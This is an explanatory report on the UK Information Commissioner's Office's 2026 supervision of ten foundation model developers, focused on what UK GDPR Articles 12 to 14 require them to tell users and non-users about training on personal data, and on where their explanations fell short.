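# What the UK data regulator found lacking in how AI developers explain their use of personal data for training (October 2026)

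## The ICO's supervision of foundation model developers

On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported on its supervision of the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence models. Ten of them had changed how they handle personal data, or had promised the ICO they would: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Developers train their models on large volumes of it, and the ICO wanted them, among other things, to explain that use more clearly to the people concerned.

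The ICO gave its report the title *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. In *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers*, the technology news site DIGIT (2026) listed among the changes clearer information for the public, stronger mechanisms for people to exercise their rights over their data, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The ten companies had "made, or committed to make" these changes, but some were further along than others. Anthropic had already updated a privacy policy, while Apple had only said that it would update its documents, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (2026).

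On the same day, the ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight, and confirmed that it had made enquiries about recent agent tests. Some of the press attention went to agents, and *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) describes the October publication as a report on agentic AI. The ten companies' changes mostly concern the older issue of how people's data gets into models and whether anyone tells them.

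The ICO oversees and enforces the UK GDPR, the UK's general data protection law, which is based on the EU regulation of the same name. During 2026/27 it is changing from an office under a single commissioner into a body with a board, the Information Commission. Its name is unsettled during the change, so the same regulator appears under different names. The cover of its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November study of online advertising, uses "Information Commission's Office".

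### Foundation models and their training data

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that many different products can use. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool that summarises emails may all run on the same one. DIGIT notes that a relatively small number of these models power many of the AI tools in use. Their developers are an obvious place for a regulator to start, because these few companies choose the training data for models that thousands of other businesses rely on.

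Developers first pre-train a model by running a vast collection of text, images or other material through it, while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that material well. They then usually fine-tune the model on further data to make it useful for particular purposes. The ICO points out in its material on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) that personal data can enter at both stages.

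Much of the pre-training data comes from web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites. A scraper that works through billions of pages will collect forum posts, staff directories, local news stories and family blogs. Poireault reports that the ICO warned that internet data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (credentials that one piece of software uses to log in to another), and that researchers have increasingly shown that training data can be recovered from a finished model.

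The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in its *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) that developers were also obtaining data through partnerships, licensing deals and "synthetic routes", which means generating the data artificially. A licence settles terms between the developer and whoever holds the data, but it does not by itself inform the people the data is about.

The developers' own users are a third source of data, through their posts on a social network or their conversations with an assistant. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) sets out the company's rules for its consumer products. Anthropic uses a person's chats and coding sessions to improve its models if the person has chosen to allow it, or has opted in some other way, such as by joining a testing programme. It may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train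 models for its safeguards team. Permission covers the whole conversation. Anthropic does not use raw files from a connected service such as Google Drive, but it may use anything the user copies from them into the chat. A user who pastes in a colleague's email may therefore be sharing the colleague's data as well.

Data protection lawyers would call that colleague a non-user for this purpose, meaning somebody whose data is in the training set but who has no account or other dealings with the developer. Users have a settings page and a privacy notice explaining what the organisation does with their data, but non-users have no reason to look for either. The ICO describes the data in generative AI as "often processed invisibly and across a complex supply chain", and sees a particular risk to people's rights when they do not know their data is being processed.

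Many users encounter a foundation model only inside another company's product, and that company has little information to pass on to them if the developer's own account is vague. The ICO and the competition authority addressed this through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of UK regulators. The DRCF's *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* argues that developers who keep control of access to their models should give the businesses that deploy them the right information about the model, so that users get a proper explanation.

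### From consultation to supervision

The ICO's interest in all this predates the supervision programme by some years. In April 2023 it published a set of questions that developers and deployers of generative AI needed to ask themselves. In January 2024 it opened a consultation in five parts, which it closed that December with the ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024). The parts covered:

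- the lawful basis for web scraping, that is, the legal ground a developer needs before it may use personal data copied from websites;
- the purposes for which an organisation may use data at different stages of a model's life;
- the accuracy of training data and of what models produce;
- how to build people's data rights into models;
- which company in the supply chain is responsible for what.

Replies came from 192 organisations and 22 members of the public.

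None of the five parts was mainly about transparency, but the lack of it became the finding that the ICO put to the industry most bluntly. Stephen Almond, then the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, wrote in the post *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information* (2024) that the regulator had found "a serious lack of transparency, especially in relation to training data". He asked developers to give people accessible and specific information.

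Almond also wrote that the consultation responses showed that the lack of transparency was damaging public trust in AI. This claim seems less secure than the finding that transparency was lacking. About nine in ten responses came from organisations, and 22 people who chose to answer a regulator's consultation are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The finding about transparency does not depend on those people, because the ICO could compare what developers told the public with what it knew about how they trained their models.

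The ICO was already dealing with individual companies. In 2024 LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, stopped training AI models on its UK members' data while it talked to the regulator. According to the law firm RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, the ICO wanted companies in that position to give users a simpler way to object, present opt-outs clearly, and explain in plain language how they use people's data in training. By January 2026 the regulator had said in *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) that its engagement had led to changes in generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. In some cases the companies stopped processing until they could meet their legal obligations.

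These dealings were piecemeal, but in its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025 the ICO turned to developers as a group. It made the development of foundation models a priority, alongside automated decision-making and biometric technology such as facial recognition. The strategy aimed to improve standards and to provide what the ICO calls regulatory certainty, meaning that companies should know in advance what it expects of them.

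In January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary wrote jointly to the Information Commissioner, asking for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation that would build on the regulator's earlier commitments on economic growth. The ICO (2026) replied on 29 May, citing its progress under the strategy. It was therefore scrutinising developers while the government was asking it to support AI innovation. The two jobs need not conflict, since a company that knows what a good privacy notice looks like can write one more easily. But the full title of the October report ends with the words "our work to create regulatory certainty", which suggests that the report is addressed to industry and ministers as well as to the people whose data is used.

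### How the programme worked

According to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, the ICO set up the supervision programme in 2025. It chose eleven companies based on the risk that they were breaking the rules, their share of the UK market, and their use of higher-risk training data.

This selection favours companies with a wide reach and those that worried the regulator, so little can be inferred from its findings about the many smaller developers, which may be better or worse. The coverage is still good for somebody in the UK who wonders which companies have trained on their data. It includes the makers of the best-known assistants, as well as a Chinese laboratory (DeepSeek), a supplier that sells mainly to businesses (Cohere) and a company best known for image generation (Stability AI). The ICO presumably included Cohere and Stability AI more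 because of risk or the kind of data they use than because of market share.

Supervision is structured engagement by the regulator to examine and improve a company's compliance. GDPRLocal's *ICO Artificial Intelligence Data Protection Rules & Enforcement*, a guide from a compliance firm that predates the October report, describes the ICO as gathering evidence on the developers' approaches to data protection and seeking assurances from them. A company can be supervised without being suspected of a particular breach, and the result is a change of practice or a commitment to one. A formal investigation starts from a possible breach by a named company and can lead to a ruling that the company broke the law and to a penalty.

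The ICO will continue working with developers who "engage constructively", Poireault reports, and will intervene where organisations expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards. There is a reasonable case for starting with supervision. It reached ten large companies in well under two years, and ten contested investigations would very probably have taken longer. But the outcome of supervision is harder to interpret. A company's presence among the ten shows that the ICO asked for something and that the company did it or agreed to, but not that the company had broken the law or that it now complies.

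The eleventh company was xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer. On 3 February 2026 the ICO (2026) announced formal investigations into X.AI LLC and X Internet Unlimited Company over the Grok AI system, after reports that people had used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The regulator then paused its supervision of xAI, and Stan reports that the investigation was still under way in October. As a result, the ICO's list includes changes for every developer in the group except xAI, the only one to face a formal investigation.

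Stan also writes that the ICO secured the ten companies' changes "after two years of scrutiny", but the programme was set up in 2025 and had run for at most 21 months, or about 16 if it began after the June strategy. Counting from the opening of the consultation in January 2024 gives nearly three years. The figure fits best if the count begins in the second half of 2024, when the ICO was dealing with LinkedIn and then published its finding on transparency. The two years would then cover the regulator's direct pressure on developers as a whole, with the eleven-company programme making up the later part.

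According to Privacy Laws & Business, the ICO has acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law and with data protection by design, the principle that an organisation should build safeguards into a system from the start. The regulator is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. One difficulty may be that a developer cannot easily remove one person's data from a model after training. However, developers can do much of the explaining without new technology. They can state plainly that they scrape the web, for what purposes, and what people can do about it. Technical limits matter only when the explanation must be very specific, such as when someone asks whether a particular page about them was in the data.

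### The report's five topics

The lawyer Alex Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* (2026) that the ICO looked at five topics in its October publication: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights over their data, whether models contain personal data, and special category data.

A finished model, essentially a very large file of numbers, may itself contain personal data about people in the training set. Researchers have extracted training data from models, which makes this hard to rule out. If a model does contain personal data, legal duties may apply to the model as well as to the data its developer collected, and may extend to other companies that obtain a copy.

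The law prohibits organisations from using special category data, such as information about a person's health, religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, unless they meet an extra legal condition. Jameson observes that broad data collection risks capturing such information, but that none of the conditions in the EU version of the law fits model development neatly. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, has proposed a partial solution in draft guidelines on scraping. Incidental collection might escape the prohibition, case by case, if the processing resembles a search engine's, the developer did not intend to collect such data, it was genuinely difficult to know beforehand whether scraping would capture it, and the developer takes measures to prevent its spread.

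The focus here is transparency, and other topics are included where they depend on it. The law gives people rights to obtain their data, to object to its use and, in some circumstances, to have it deleted, but someone who doesn't know that a developer copied their old forum posts will not think to use these rights.

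## What UK law requires developers to tell people

UK law requires an organisation that uses personal data to tell the people concerned, whether or not they ask. Lawyers call this the right to be informed, and the ICO's *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024) lists it first among people's data rights.

The rules are in the UK GDPR. Its formal title is still *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), but Parliament has amended the UK's copy since Brexit, and the latest changes to the duty to inform took effect on 5 February and 19 June 2026. Article 5 sets a general principle of transparency, and Article 12 sets a standard for how the information is written. Article 13 lists what a notice must contain when an organisation gets data from the person it is about, and Article 14 does the same for data from anywhere else. The duties fall on the controller,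 the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For training data this is normally the developer, even if a contractor does the scraping on its instructions.

### Transparency and plain language

Article 5(1)(a) requires an organisation to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner", and Article 5(2) makes it responsible for showing that it does. Article 5 does not specify what a privacy notice must say, but it also has no exception for cases where telling people would be too much work. Article 14 has such an exception, which lifts only the requirements of Article 14. A developer excused from contacting people individually must therefore still be transparent in whatever other ways it can.

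Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. The organisation must take particular care when it addresses a child. It must provide the information free of charge and normally in writing, which includes electronic means.

A privacy notice can't easily be both concise and complete, because the articles that follow require about a dozen items and model training is hard to explain briefly. Many organisations use a layered notice, with a short statement on top and the detail behind links. That can work well if the short statement includes the important information. The sentence "we may use publicly available information to improve our services" is short and contains no jargon, but it would be hard to call it intelligible, because a reader could easily miss that the company copies web pages in bulk and trains AI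 models on them.

### When the data comes from the person

Article 13 covers data that an organisation collects from the person directly, such as account details, uploaded photographs and conversations with a chatbot. The organisation must give its notice at the time it obtains the data. The notice has to cover:

- who the controller is and how to contact it, along with its data protection officer if it has one;
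- the purposes of the processing and the legal basis for it;
- the legitimate interests that the organisation is pursuing, if it relies on them as its legal basis;
- who will receive the data, at least by category;
- any transfer of the data to another country, and the safeguards for it;
- how long the organisation will keep the data, or how it will decide;
- the person's rights to obtain, correct, erase or move their data, to restrict its use and to object to it;
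- the right to withdraw consent, if the organisation relies on consent;
- the right to complain to the organisation itself, and to the regulator;
- whether the person is obliged to supply the data, and what happens if they do not;
- any automated decision-making for which the law requires safeguards, with meaningful information about the logic involved.

Since 19 June 2026, developers have also had to tell people about their right to complain to the organisation itself, so notices written before then probably need updating. The ICO's *How do we ensure transparency in AI?* (2023) lists the purposes, retention periods and recipients as the minimum information for AI systems. It also says developers must provide the information when they collect the data and before they train a model on it.

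Under Article 13(3), an organisation that later wants to use the data for a new purpose must first tell people what that purpose is. This matters a great deal for companies that ran a social network or an email service long before they trained models. Their users supplied the data to talk to friends or look for work, and a privacy notice from that time is unlikely to have mentioned foundation models. These companies can usually reach their users by email or in the app, so they have little excuse for not telling them.

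Until February 2026, Article 13 of the UK GDPR had no exception for cases where giving notice was difficult. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a narrow one. An organisation does not have to give notice of a new purpose if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and if the new use is "for (and only for)" scientific or historical research, archiving in the public interest or statistics. It must still make the information public.

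A developer might plausibly describe model training as scientific research. According to the Explanatory Notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025*, research can count as scientific whether it is publicly or privately funded, and even if a company carries it out commercially, as long as it can reasonably be described as scientific. But the words "and only for" are a serious obstacle for a company that trains a model to sell access to it. The exception also covers only the notice of a new purpose. The developer must still give users the original notice when it collects their data, however much effort that takes.

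### When the data comes from elsewhere

Article 14 applies to personal data in scraped web pages, licensed archives and purchased datasets, and to what one person tells a chatbot about another. It requires nearly the same information as Article 13, but the organisation must also state the categories of personal data and their source, including whether that source was publicly accessible. It does not have to say whether the person was obliged to supply the data, because the person did not supply it.

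The source is probably the most useful item on the list for somebody who wonders whether a model was trained on their old posts, but the law leaves some doubt about how precisely developers must describe it. The article refers to the source from which the data "originate", which suggests a specific one. But one of the recitals (the explanatory preamble to the regulation), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14*, allows general information where an organisation cannot give the origin because it has used various sources. Developers and industry bodies took a similarly broad view in the consultation summarised in the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, arguing that public notices explaining in general terms that they use publicly accessible data were enough. Some thought a category as broad as "publicly-accessible information" was appropriate, rather than an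 exhaustive list.

This seems to stretch the recital. A crawler works from web addresses, so a developer that runs one can record which sites it visited. The developer may be unable to say which site a particular person's data came from, but it could still publish the sites' names. The recital fits better where a developer has merged old datasets from many suppliers and nobody kept track of their origins.

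The deadline is also different. The organisation must inform the person within a reasonable period after obtaining the data, and within one month at the latest. If it uses the data to contact the person, it must provide the information by the first contact. If it intends to pass the data to somebody else, it must provide the information by the time it first does so. The month starts when the developer gets the data, which may be long before a model exists. A developer that scrapes a site in January and first explains this when it launches the model in October is about eight months late.

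A developer that obtains a ready-made dataset from another company must give its own notice to the people whose data it contains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB)'s *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) take this approach to the parallel EU rules, under which the scraper and the developer are in principle each responsible for their own processing. In theory, a person whose blog is in a widely shared dataset should therefore hear from every developer that trains on it.

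### The exception for disproportionate effort

Developers do not usually contact people individually about using their old blog posts, and the main legal reason is an exception in Article 14(5). An organisation need not provide the information to the extent that doing so "is impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort". A related exception covers cases where providing the information would probably defeat or seriously impair the purpose of the processing.

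Whether the effort is disproportionate depends, among other things, on the number of people, the age of the data and any appropriate safeguards. For a large web scrape, the first two nearly always favour the developer, because the data may cover hundreds of millions of people and some of the pages will be decades old. Developers have more control over safeguards, since they can filter out names and contact details to reduce the harm of leaving people uninformed. Slaughter and May's *ICO looks at individuals rights in GenAI* reports that, in its 2024 analysis, the ICO thought the exception likely to apply to web-scraped datasets, though it also thought that people would not reasonably expect developers to use their data in this way.

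A developer that relies on the exception must still take appropriate measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests, including making the information public. Developers usually do this with a notice on their website. Article 14 sets no date for publication, but a developer that has told people nothing after a month has neither given notice nor met the terms of the exception, so the sensible reading is that the one-month limit applies to publication too.

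The 2025 Act rewrote this part of the article with effect from 5 February 2026. The ICO's 2024 consultation response cites the old exception, Article 14(5)(b), which no longer exists in UK law. The exception for effort is now in Article 14(5)(e), and the one for impaired purposes is in Article 14(5)(f). Parliament also moved the three factors from a recital into the article itself and kept the duty to publish, which is now in Article 14(7).

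Parliament also removed wording that applied the exception "in particular" to archiving, research and statistics. Critics could use that wording to argue that the drafters did not have commercial AI companies in mind. A recital still contains such wording, so critics can still make a weaker form of the argument, but on balance the amendment makes a developer's position a little more comfortable than it was when the ICO gave its view in 2024.

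Awkwardly, the exception gets easier to claim as scraping gets less selective. A company that copies one forum with 5,000 members may have to write to all of them, while a company that copies the whole web can argue that there are too many people to contact. The developer's case for not contacting an author also gets stronger as the post gets older, although somebody who wrote in 2009 had much less reason to expect AI training than somebody who writes today.

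The law firm Cripps raised a similar concern in its consultation response, saying the ICO's analysis came close to inviting developers to rely on the exception whenever they handle a lot of records. It also said the analysis did not make clear when the exception was appropriate or how far a developer had to go in publicising its notice. Civil society groups and the creative industries objected more broadly, telling the ICO that scraping is invisible to the people concerned and cannot meet their reasonable expectations, even allowing for the exception.

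Most scraped pages come without contact details, so a developer that wanted to write to everyone would first have to find out who they were and where they lived, and would end up holding far more personal data than it started with. This is a strong argument against requiring individual letters for a general web scrape, but it doesn't excuse a vague public notice. A developer that doesn't have to contact people individually could reasonably be expected to put some of the effort it saves into explaining itself properly. The ICO took roughly this position in 2024, when it told developers and the companies that deploy their models to improve transparency "in a way that is meaningful rather than a token gesture".

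### The same facts by two routes

Suppose a man wrote on a public debt-advice forum in 2009, under his own name, that he had lost his job at a particular firm and was three months behind with his mortgage. In 2026 a developer's crawler copies the page. In the same week a woman types the same facts about herself into the developer's chatbot and asks for help with a letter to her bank. The developer uses both texts for training.

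Article 13 covers the woman. The developer must give her the full notice by the time it obtains her message, which in practice means when she opens an account, or on the first screen if the chatbot does not require one. It must tell her that training is one of the purposes, what the legal basis is, how long it will keep her conversation and what rights she has. If it decides to start training on conversations after she has signed up, it must tell her before it does so, which it can do by email or with a message in the app. She may well click past all of this, but she is given the information by a company she knows she is dealing with, while she can still choose what to type.

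If she adds that her brother lent her money and is now in difficulty himself, Article 14 governs what the developer must tell the brother, as it does for the man on the forum.

On paper, that man is entitled to even more information than the woman. Within a month, the developer should give him nearly everything on her list, plus the categories of data it holds about him and where it got them. But the developer has his name and not his address. To write to him, it would have to find the right person among everyone who shares his name, 17 years after the post, and then do the same for everybody else in the dataset. It will rely on the exception, and it has a good case. That would leave him with only a page on the developer's website, addressed to the general public.

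To benefit from that page, the man would have to suspect that an AI company had copied the forum, and guess which one. He would need to find the company's notice for non-users, which may be separate from its customer policy. If the notice describes the source only as publicly available information, he would have to work out that this includes a post he has probably forgotten. He would have to repeat the search for every other developer that might hold the same forum page. Many respondents told the ICO that most people are ill-equipped to do this kind of thing, and that organisations should not rely on them to find the right information.

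| | The woman using the chatbot | The man on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Governing article | Article 13 | Article 14 |
| Deadline | When the developer obtains her message | Within one month of the scrape |
| Extra contents | Whether she is obliged to supply the data | Categories of data, and their source |
| Likely route | Sign-up screen, app or email | Public page on the developer's website |
| Exception for effort | None for the original notice | Article 14(5)(e), if the developer also publishes the information |

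So the person who already has some idea of what is happening gets the better notice. The man could hardly have avoided this by being careful, because he wrote his post long before the chatbot existed.

Developers sometimes have a better way to reach people like him. The forum's operator may still have its members' email addresses, and a developer that licensed the archive instead of scraping it could make a message to members a term of the licence. The exception applies only "to the extent that" informing people is impossible or disproportionate, so a developer with an easy way to reach some of them would find it harder to claim that it need not try.

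### What EU rules would add

Much of the wording of Articles 13 and 14 is still identical in UK and EU law, including the requirement to state the source. The EDPB's reading does not bind the ICO or the UK courts. It is also still a draft, which the board adopted on 7 July 2026 and opened for comment until 30 October. Jameson finds that UK and EU guidance for generative AI developers broadly aligns but differs in practical detail and required documentation.

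The EDPB is stricter on the exception than the current UK text. EU law still has the words "in particular", which the board takes to mean that organisations should not routinely rely on the exception unless they are engaged in archiving, research or statistics. A developer using it must weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing, but can do this for the dataset as a whole. UK law does not mention the effect on people, but its list of factors is open-ended, so the ICO could take the same approach.

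Two of the board's examples show when it would require a developer to notify people individually. In the first, a developer collects a very large volume of social media and forum posts, going back 20 years, from pages without direct identifiers. Notifying each person would be disproportionate, so the developer publishes the information instead. In the second, a developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people. The developer has their full names and email addresses and must inform each of them.

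The man on the forum does not fit either example. His post is old and part of a huge collection, as in the first, but he signed it with his full name. The developer in that example excludes pages on which people are directly identifiable, so a developer that followed it would not have kept his post. Neither example probably covers most real web scrapes, which include enormous numbers of people, many of them named, whom the developer has no practical way to contact.

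The board's larger demand is that the public notice, besides its usual contents, should describe the characteristics of the developer's crawler and precisely indicate its sources. If a complete list is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, the developer should list as many sources as it can, describe the types it has left out and explain why. As good practice, the board also recommends giving, where possible, the domain names and web addresses of the scraped pages in searchable form, with the dates of collection. A developer that uses somebody else's scraped dataset should say how to contact the company that supplied it.

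The source is the only one of these details that UK legislation expressly requires. A UK notice that names only broad types of website may or may not be specific enough, but Article 14 does not require the developer to describe its crawler, explain the gaps in its list or let people search it. A searchable list would help the man on the forum most, because he could type in the forum's address and see whether it was listed.

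Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. "General-purpose AI model" is the Act's term for roughly what the ICO calls a foundation model. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market. The duty covers all training content, whether or not it includes personal data. The legislators said it was meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights.

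The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. A developer that uses it gives the approximate size of its training data and the kinds of content in it, names the large public datasets it used, and states whether it trained on licensed material, synthetic data or what users typed into its products. For scraped data, it names its crawlers, gives the period of collection and lists the domains from which it took the most content. Larger companies list the top 10 per cent of domains, and smaller ones list fewer. A UK privacy notice does not have to include the dataset names, sizes or list of top domains.

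The summary is public, so people in the UK can read it too if the developer offers the same model in the EU. But it is a poor substitute for a privacy notice, because the developer does not have to include its legal basis, how long it keeps personal data or how to object. The 10 per cent threshold also favours big websites. A small debt-advice forum with a few thousand pages could easily fall below it, and the man could then read the whole summary without learning whether his post was used.

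## The shortcomings the ICO found in developers' explanations

The broadest shortcoming the ICO has recorded is still the one from 2024, a serious lack of transparency about training data. Press accounts of the October 2026 report describe what developers changed and what the ICO expects of them, but they don't list each company's failings or how many developers fell short on each point. The changes suggest what the ICO asked about, but they are weak evidence of what it found, because a company may agree to add a detail that the law did not strictly require.

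The ICO's expectations are easier to establish. Poireault lists four things the ICO said developers must do when they train models on personal data: identify a lawful basis, provide "meaningful transparency", enable people to exercise their rights, and show that they have safeguards that materially reduce risk. In its guidance, the ICO normally uses "must" for legal requirements, "should" for what it expects unless an organisation has a good reason to do otherwise, and "could" for options. Developers must therefore be transparent, but they have much freedom in how. When Almond told them in 2024 to start explaining themselves, he wrote only that this "could involve" accessible and specific information.

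### Who is told

The duty to inform covers both users and non-users, and the ICO's general guidance, *How do we ensure transparency in AI?*, says that developers must consider their obligations to both groups before they begin processing. In one of the changes reported in October, Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users, according to Privacy Laws & Business. The word "updating" implies that Anthropic already had such a policy, so the problem was presumably its contents. Anthropic's change doesn't show whether any of the other nine developers had no notice for non-users.

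A developer whose only notice is for customers and doesn't cover people in scraped data would be in a weak legal position, because the exception for disproportionate effort does not remove the duty to publish. The Italian data protection authority had already made this demand in spring 2023, when it restricted ChatGPT. One of its conditions for lifting the restriction was a notice about training addressed to both users and non-users. OpenAI published one within weeks.

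Users should be the easiest people to inform, because they have accounts and can read explanations on screen. The best independent evidence on how developers treat them comes from a Stanford University study. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman, Capstick and colleagues, 2025) examines how six American developers describe their use of people's chats. The researchers read the companies' privacy policies and the linked sub-policies and help pages, and coded them using a scheme based on the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. The six companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, are all among the ICO's ten.

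All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats in training. King and colleagues concluded that the policies often lacked essential information about the companies' practices.

Even after reading the documents systematically, a team of specialists could report only whether a company "appeared" to train on children's conversations. An ordinary user who skims one policy while signing up is unlikely to find a clearer answer.

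The term "by default" also needs care. When Anthropic began training on consumer chats in 2025, it asked users to choose whether to allow this, on a screen where the switch was already set to allow it. Anthropic can fairly say that it asked people, but King and colleagues can also fairly call this training by default, because the chats of users who click straight through are used for training. A notice that said only "we use your chats if you allow it" would be true, but it would omit the preset switch, which determines what happens to most people who are in a hurry.

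The Stanford study supports the ICO's general complaint, but it has little bearing on non-users because it covers chats, not scraped pages. It also judges policies against Californian law, and a policy could omit something that California requires and UK law does not, or the reverse. Because the study relied on documents, it could establish what the companies disclosed but not what they did with the data.

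### What data, and from where

In its 2024 finding, the ICO singled out training data, and outside evidence matches its findings most closely on this point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. Each point is awarded for adequately disclosing one specific piece of information, called an indicator. The indicators cover how the company built the model, what the model can do and how people use it after release.

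The index covers 13 companies. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with the computing power used for training and the effects of the models after release.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much more secretive the industry became. The 2025 edition added indicators, including some on how companies acquire data, so a company could lose points without withdrawing anything it had published. It also added companies that the index had not scored before, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The finding that training data is one of the weakest areas is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

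Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are in both the index and the Stanford study. Of the ICO's other five developers, Microsoft is only in the Stanford study and DeepSeek is only in the index. Neither source covers Apple, Cohere or Stability AI, so neither can be used to check the ICO's work on those three.

The index also doesn't measure compliance with the UK GDPR. Many of its indicators are unrelated to personal data, and it gives credit for information in technical papers that the public is unlikely to read. A developer might score well by describing its datasets at length and still have a poor privacy notice. A developer is less likely to score poorly on training data and have a good notice, because a company that won't tell researchers where its data comes from probably isn't telling the public either.

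The ICO's published wording still leaves open how specific a developer must be about its sources, and whether "publicly available information" is enough. The same vagueness affects users of companies with several products. King and colleagues found that such companies may combine what people type into a chatbot with data from their other services. If a person has a search history, a shopping account and a social media profile at the same company, "your data" could include any of these as well as their chats. A notice that describes only the chats would leave out data that the user never expected to be used with an AI model.

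### For which purposes, and at which stage

Privacy Laws & Business describes two companies' changes in detail, and both concern the purposes for which they use data. Anthropic's policy for non-users now explains its "distinct purposes" across the development of a model, and Apple has promised to state the purposes for which it processes training data. The ICO probably raised the subject with other developers too, but two examples chosen by a trade publication don't show how common the problem was.

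The law requires developers to state their purposes in every notice, but it is difficult to decide how finely to divide them. In its second call for evidence on generative AI, in February 2024, the ICO took the view that developing a model and developing an application based on it are different purposes. It also warned that developers who define a purpose very broadly will find it hard to explain what processing it covers.

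A developer might use the post that the man wrote on a debt-advice forum about his mortgage arrears in three ways. It might first use the post in pre-training, as one of billions of texts from which the model learns how people write. It might then use the post to train a filter that recognises financial information, and later include it in a smaller collection for fine-tuning an assistant that gives advice on debt. The man may not mind the first use, could well approve of the second, and might strongly dislike the third, which relies much more on his particular circumstances. "To develop and improve our services" covers all three, so he can't tell which he would be objecting to.

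Developers can reasonably reply that they often do not know what a general model will be used for when they collect the data. In 2024 the ICO said they should consider what kinds of product the model could lead to and what it will be able to do. This advice is of limited help with a model that is meant to do nearly everything. But a developer knows the stages of its own process and can explain how it uses data at each one without predicting any products. For example, it can say that it uses scraped pages for pre-training and not for fine-tuning, or that it uses flagged conversations only for safety work. Anthropic is reported to have added roughly this kind of explanation.

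A vague purpose may also cause legal problems beyond the notice itself. The ICO thought in 2024 that people do not expect developers to use their scraped data. If so, Slaughter and May observe, such use arguably conflicts with the principles of fairness and purpose limitation. Purpose limitation requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. A clearer notice would not settle the argument in the developer's favour, but a developer that has never specified its purposes would find it harder to defend its position.

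### Which filters and safeguards

Apple has also promised to describe its safety measures and "exclusion filters" in both its privacy documentation and its legitimate interests assessment (LIA), the written test that supports the lawful basis most developers use. An exclusion filter is software that removes material from the training data, such as particular websites or text that looks like a phone number.

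It is less clear that leaving filters out of a public notice breaks any rule. Articles 13 and 14 require a notice to mention safeguards for sending data abroad, but they don't mention filters. According to Poireault, the ICO demands that developers "show" that their safeguards materially reduce risk. A developer could do that in an unpublished assessment for the regulator. So the ICO's "must" seems to apply to having safeguards and being able to prove it, while describing them to the public is probably closer to a "should".

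There is still a good case for publishing them, because someone worried about passwords or email signatures in scraped pages will want to know whether the developer tries to remove such details. Practice varies even for users' data. King and colleagues found that some of the six companies said they removed identifying details from chats before training, but others did not.

A short description of a filter can also mislead. OpenAI has said that it removes websites that mainly aggregate personal information, such as directories that sell people's addresses. That is specific enough for a reader to see that the filter would not remove a local news story or a forum post. A statement such as "We take steps to reduce personal data in training" sounds more protective but is less informative. Filters find email addresses and phone numbers fairly easily because these have a regular form, but they are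 worse at catching a paragraph that describes someone's illness and names his village. A candid developer would describe what its filters usually miss as well as what they remove.

### How easily people can find and understand it

Clear language and easy access are legal requirements under Article 12. The ICO gives more practical advice in its general material on AI, under the label of "ways to meet our expectations", which makes the items options more than rules. It suggests that organisations:

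- explain the processing in everyday language, without jargon or overly complex accounts of the AI;
- avoid hiding the information in lengthy terms and conditions;
- be proactive in making people aware of it, and make it easy to reach;
- combine techniques such as layered notices, dashboards, icons and "just-in-time" notices, which appear at the moment when someone is about to hand over data;
- check that people understand the information, for instance by testing it on users.

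Most of these techniques work best for people who already use the product. A just-in-time notice reaches only someone looking at the screen where it appears, and a dashboard normally requires an account. Non-users can read the layered web page, but only if they find it. The "proactive" technique could help them most, but developers would probably find it the most awkward, since it might mean advertising or asking the operators of large forums to tell their members.

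The suggested testing would also work for non-users, and it would be cheap. A developer could show its notice to a few hundred people who have never used its products, then ask whether the company might have copied something they once posted and what they could do about it. If most could not answer, the developer would find it hard to claim "meaningful transparency". A regulator could run the same test on all ten companies to measure the problem without relying on lawyers' opinions of the notices' wording.

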